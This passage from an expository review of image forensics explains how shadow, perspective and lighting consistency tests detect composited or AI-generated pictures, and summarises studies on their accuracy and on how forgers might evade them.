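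Their other objection applies even to a perfect detector, because people edit photographs for harmless reasons. If one legitimate user in ten submits a picture with a beauty filter, a system that rejects every edited picture will turn away 10 percent of those users. A detector that ignores content cannot solve this problem, because telling a harmless edit from one that disguises a person requires looking at what changed in the face.

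## Detectors that check shadows, perspective and lighting

Shahjahan and colleagues tried to make detectors ignore what a picture shows. Analysts in an older branch of forensics instead check whether the scene is physically possible. Real scenes follow the rules of geometry and optics, so a clear violation is evidence of a fake, whatever software made the picture.

### Lines that have to meet

A camera maps a point (X, Y, Z) in the scene, where Z is its distance in front of the camera, to the position

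(fX/Z, fY/Z)

in the picture, where f is the focal length. If a straight line runs into the distance in the direction (a, b, c), its image approaches the point (fa/c, fb/c). This point doesn't depend on where the line starts, so all parallel lines that recede from the camera share the same vanishing point. In a photograph of a kitchen, for example, the edge of a counter and the floor joints parallel to it must point to the same place.

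Similarly, the top of a post, the tip of its shadow and the light source lie on a straight line, which is also straight in the picture. Suppose one post has its shadow tip at (0, 0) and its top at (100, 200), in pixels, and another has them at (600, 0) and (500, 200). The two lines meet at (300, 600), so the light must be there. If a forger pastes in a third post with its shadow tip at (900, 0) and its top at (850, 200), its line is 450 pixels to the right of the light at the light's height.

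Real shadows are rarely sharp enough for an analyst to match a point in the shadow to the exact point on the object that cast it. *Exposing Photo Manipulation with Inconsistent Shadows* (Kee, O'Brien and Farid, 2013) therefore lets the analyst mark a range of possible directions from each shadow point, wide enough to cover the object that might have cast the shadow. A program then checks whether any one position for the light fits all the ranges. The test assumes a single dominant light source, such as the sun or a flash.

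One shadow is weak evidence, because a randomly placed light satisfied a single constraint with a median probability of 0.73. The probability fell to 0.10 with five constraints and to 0.01 with 20. Kee and colleagues also simulated about a million composite pictures whose parts had different lighting. With 20 constraints, the test caught 80 percent of the composites when the light directions differed by 35 degrees. With 50 constraints, a difference of 10 degrees was enough.

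The test raised no false alarms in these simulations, but the program placed the constraints, so there was no human error. When five people tried the method after an hour's training, all completed the analysis, though one entered an invalid constraint. An independent expert can check for such a mistake by looking at the marked shadow, whereas an error in a neural network's score is much harder to check for.

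### Lighting along an outline

Light also leaves evidence in an object's shading. For a matt surface of uniform colour under one distant light, the brightness of a lit point is

I = N · L + A,

where N is the direction the surface faces, L gives the light's direction and strength, and A is the ambient light. An analyst usually can't recover N from a single photograph, but along an object's outline the surface faces sideways, so the outline itself gives N.

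Suppose the outline of a face has a brightness of 160 where it faces right, 140 where it faces up and 171 halfway between. The solution is A = 100 and L = (60, 40), so in the plane of the picture, the light comes from the right, about 34 degrees above horizontal. If a similar calculation for another person in the picture shows light coming from the left, one of the two people may come from another photograph.

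*Exposing Digital Forgeries in Complex Lighting Environments* (Johnson and Farid, 2007) extended this approach to scenes with several lights. The method summarises the lighting along an object's outline in five numbers, which an analyst can compare between objects.

The method can work on poor-quality images because it depends on broad differences in brightness. Shrinking and compressing a picture destroys faint relations between neighbouring pixels but leaves the bright side of a face bright. Matern, Riess and Stamminger (2019), in *Gradient-Based Illumination Description for Image Forgery Detection*, tested this on 450 photographs of two people, 150 of which had one person pasted in. They compared Johnson and Farid's method, two detectors that use pixel statistics, and their own method, which measures shading across the whole body. The table gives each method's AUC.

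| Method | Original test images | 960 pixels, JPEG quality 70 | 600 pixels, JPEG quality 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise statistics | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Neural network trained on pixel statistics | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Johnson and Farid's outline method | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Matern and colleagues' shading method | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

Compression reduced the pixel detectors almost to chance but barely affected the lighting methods. However, Johnson and Farid's method was weak even on the original images. It needs a carefully traced outline, but in this test a program drew the outlines automatically. On laboratory photographs with clean outlines, its AUC was 0.73 to 0.77.

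Attackers can also target a lighting test directly. In *3D Lighting-Based Image Forgery Detection Using Shape-from-Shading*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2012) changed the brightness of a computer-generated sphere near its outline so that the five numbers matched another scene's lighting. On a scale from 0 to 1, the measured difference from that scene's lighting fell from 0.24 to 0.00003, although the centre of the sphere kept its old shading. They then proposed a test that estimates the object's three-dimensional shape and uses its whole surface. As with contrast and JPEG compression, the attack exploited a limited measurement, and the analysts responded by measuring more.

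### Geometric errors in generated pictures

Image generators learn from pictures and usually have no explicit model of the scene. In *Perspective (In)consistency of Paint by Text*, Farid (2022) examined pictures from DALL·E 2, an early text-to-image generator. In all 25 kitchens, the floor tiles had consistent vanishing points, but the counters did not match them. None of 25 pictures of cubes in sunshine had shadows consistent with a single light source, and 22 of 25 mirror reflections were obviously wrong. Farid did not run the same checks on real photographs, so the experiment gives no false-positive rate.

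Errors in lighting were harder to find. In *Lighting (In)consistency of Paint by Text*, Farid (2022) found that the lighting on 50 generated concrete spheres broadly resembled the lighting on 50 photographed ones. The lighting was less consistent between spheres in the same generated picture, but again there was no comparison with photographs of several spheres.

Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, automated the search for such errors. They trained three classifiers, each on one kind of geometric information taken from a picture instead of the picture itself. The first receives the outlines of objects and their shadows, the second a list of straight lines, and the third a map of how each part of the scene is oriented relative to the horizon. The real pictures showed interiors and street scenes, and the image generator Kandinsky 3 produced the fakes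 from captions of the real pictures.

To test whether geometry adds anything to pixel evidence, the researchers also trained an ordinary detector on pixels and selected the pictures it was unsure about. On these pictures, the pixel detector had an AUC of about 0.5, while the best geometric classifier reached 0.82 on interiors, 0.84 on street scenes and 0.80 on a mixture. Only a small minority of the pictures were this hard, since the pixel detector had an AUC of 0.99 on the full set of interiors. But a forger who erases traces would try to make every picture hard for a pixel detector, and geometric evidence would then matter more.

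The classifiers also worked on pictures from four other generators, including DALL·E 3 and Adobe Firefly, but failed on those from a fifth, DeepFloyd. A classifier trained on DeepFloyd's pictures recognised them but did poorly on pictures from other generators. The classifiers had therefore learned something more specific than the general rules of perspective.

All these generators date from 2023 or earlier. In 2025, researchers still regarded geometric errors as a common flaw. *ControlVP* (2025) offers a tool for correcting inconsistent vanishing points, and *AIGI-Holmes* (2025), a detector that explains its verdicts, instructs a language model to look for inconsistent shadows and perspective. Neither the tool nor the instruction shows how often current generators make such errors, so the detection rates from 2023 may be badly out of date. Farid suggested in 2022 that larger models might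 eventually learn consistent perspective. A shadow that no possible light could cast is still evidence that a picture is fake, but consistent shadows may be only weak evidence that it is real.

### Physical evidence and accidental cues

A detector may learn to flag portraits because most of the fakes in its training data were portraits. Such a detector also responds to content, but it doesn't test whether the scene is possible. Its cue can't distinguish a fake portrait from a real one, and it stops being useful when the mix of subjects changes. The rule about shadows applies equally to portraits and street scenes.

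Sarkar and colleagues' classifiers fall between the two. Simple summaries, such as the number of lines or shadows in a picture, separated real from generated images with AUCs of 0.58 to 0.75. A room with few lines can still be geometrically correct, so part of the difference lies in what the generated images show or how they frame it. Many of the real street scenes came from driving footage, where the camera usually has a similar height and angle. A classifier could learn that viewpoint and flag a street shown from a different one, even if its perspective is correct.

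Sarkar and colleagues give two reasons to think the classifiers also detect real errors. The full classifiers did better than the simple summaries, and maps of the image areas that influenced their decisions often highlighted visibly wrong shadows or lines. Sarkar and colleagues also tested recent photographs from social media and other websites, which makes it less likely that the classifiers had merely learned features specific to one collection. A stronger test would use rendered pairs of scenes with the same objects and viewpoint, one with correct shadows and one with shadows moved. Only a classifier that relies on physical errors, not subject matter, should be able to tell the two scenes apart.

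### What attacks leave in the scene

Erasing a generator's traces does not repair a wrong shadow. In the example with three posts, the forger would have to move the tip of the third shadow 225 pixels to the right. A trace attack usually changes pixel values by a few grey levels, and the semantic constraint requires it to leave the scene unchanged. Printing the picture and photographing the print doesn't repair the shadow either. A camera maps straight lines on a flat print to straight lines, so lines that didn't meet at a single point in the original won't in the copy.

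Automated scene tests are less secure than this suggests. Sarkar and colleagues' classifiers receive only the lines and shadows that other programs find in the pixels, and several of those programs are neural networks. An attacker might be able to add noise to an image that makes such a program miss a shadow. An analyst who marks the shadows by hand would not have this problem.

Scene tests can check little in portraits altered by semantic attacks. Lipstick changes the colour of the lips but not the direction of the light or the outline of the head. Lightening the skin may not change the estimated light direction either. If every brightness value in the earlier example rises by 10 percent, so do A and L, and the estimate stays at 34 degrees. A smile moves the cheeks and may alter small shadows, but a generator trained on many smiling portraits can redraw these plausibly. Portraits also tend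 to have no receding parallel lines and no second person whose lighting an analyst could compare.

A forger can use content to avoid the scene tests. When Farid asked DALL·E 2 for cubes on a cloudy day, the pictures had no shadows to check. This is a semantic attack on a shadow test, and it doesn't change what most fake pictures are meant to convey. It might still fail if the picture is presented as showing a particular place and date for which weather records exist. Flash has a similar effect on lighting tests. In another collection that Matern and colleagues used, many of the composites combined people photographed with a frontal flash, and Johnson and Farid's method scored 0.50, the same as guessing.

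A more careful forger can correct the geometry without changing the message. Kee and colleagues moved a toy robot's shadow along the lines that led to the light, and the altered picture passed their test. They acknowledge that an informed forger could use the test to check a forgery. *ControlVP* lets a user mark the outlines of buildings and choose where they should converge. It is meant to make generated pictures more useful, for instance in architecture, but a forger could use it to remove the perspective errors that an analyst looks for.

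### What a forger has to keep

Someone who fakes evidence of a bribe can change the weather but must keep the person, the envelope and the gesture of taking it. How much this restricts semantic attacks is largely unknown, because the published experiments mostly measure realism and identity. Meng and colleagues asked people whether AVA's edited faces looked natural. Shapira and colleagues asked whether two pictures showed the same person. Abdullah and colleagues measured how well a face matched the requested edit, such as a smile, but not whether the picture still served its original purpose. Their synthetic faces depicted no real person and no event, so there was no message for an edit to damage.

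AVA's results indirectly show how much a forger is hindered by having to leave some attributes of a face unchanged. On StyleGAN faces, a forger who had to keep the skin tone, hair colour and hairstyle would have done almost as well against five of the six detectors as an unrestricted one, but a forger who could change only the earrings would have done much worse. Between these extremes, the effect depends on which attributes matter to the picture's message. For example, closing a politician's eyes could ruin a picture of them signing a document, but reshaping their eyebrows probably would not.

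Researchers could measure this by giving attackers a set of forgeries to edit, each showing a specific person doing a specific thing. One group of viewers would see the original forgeries and another the edited versions, and both would describe who was in the picture and what was happening. An attack would succeed only if the picture evaded the detector and viewers still understood its message. If an attack evaded the detector on 90 percent of the pictures but preserved the message in only 40 percent of those, its success rate would be 36 percent.
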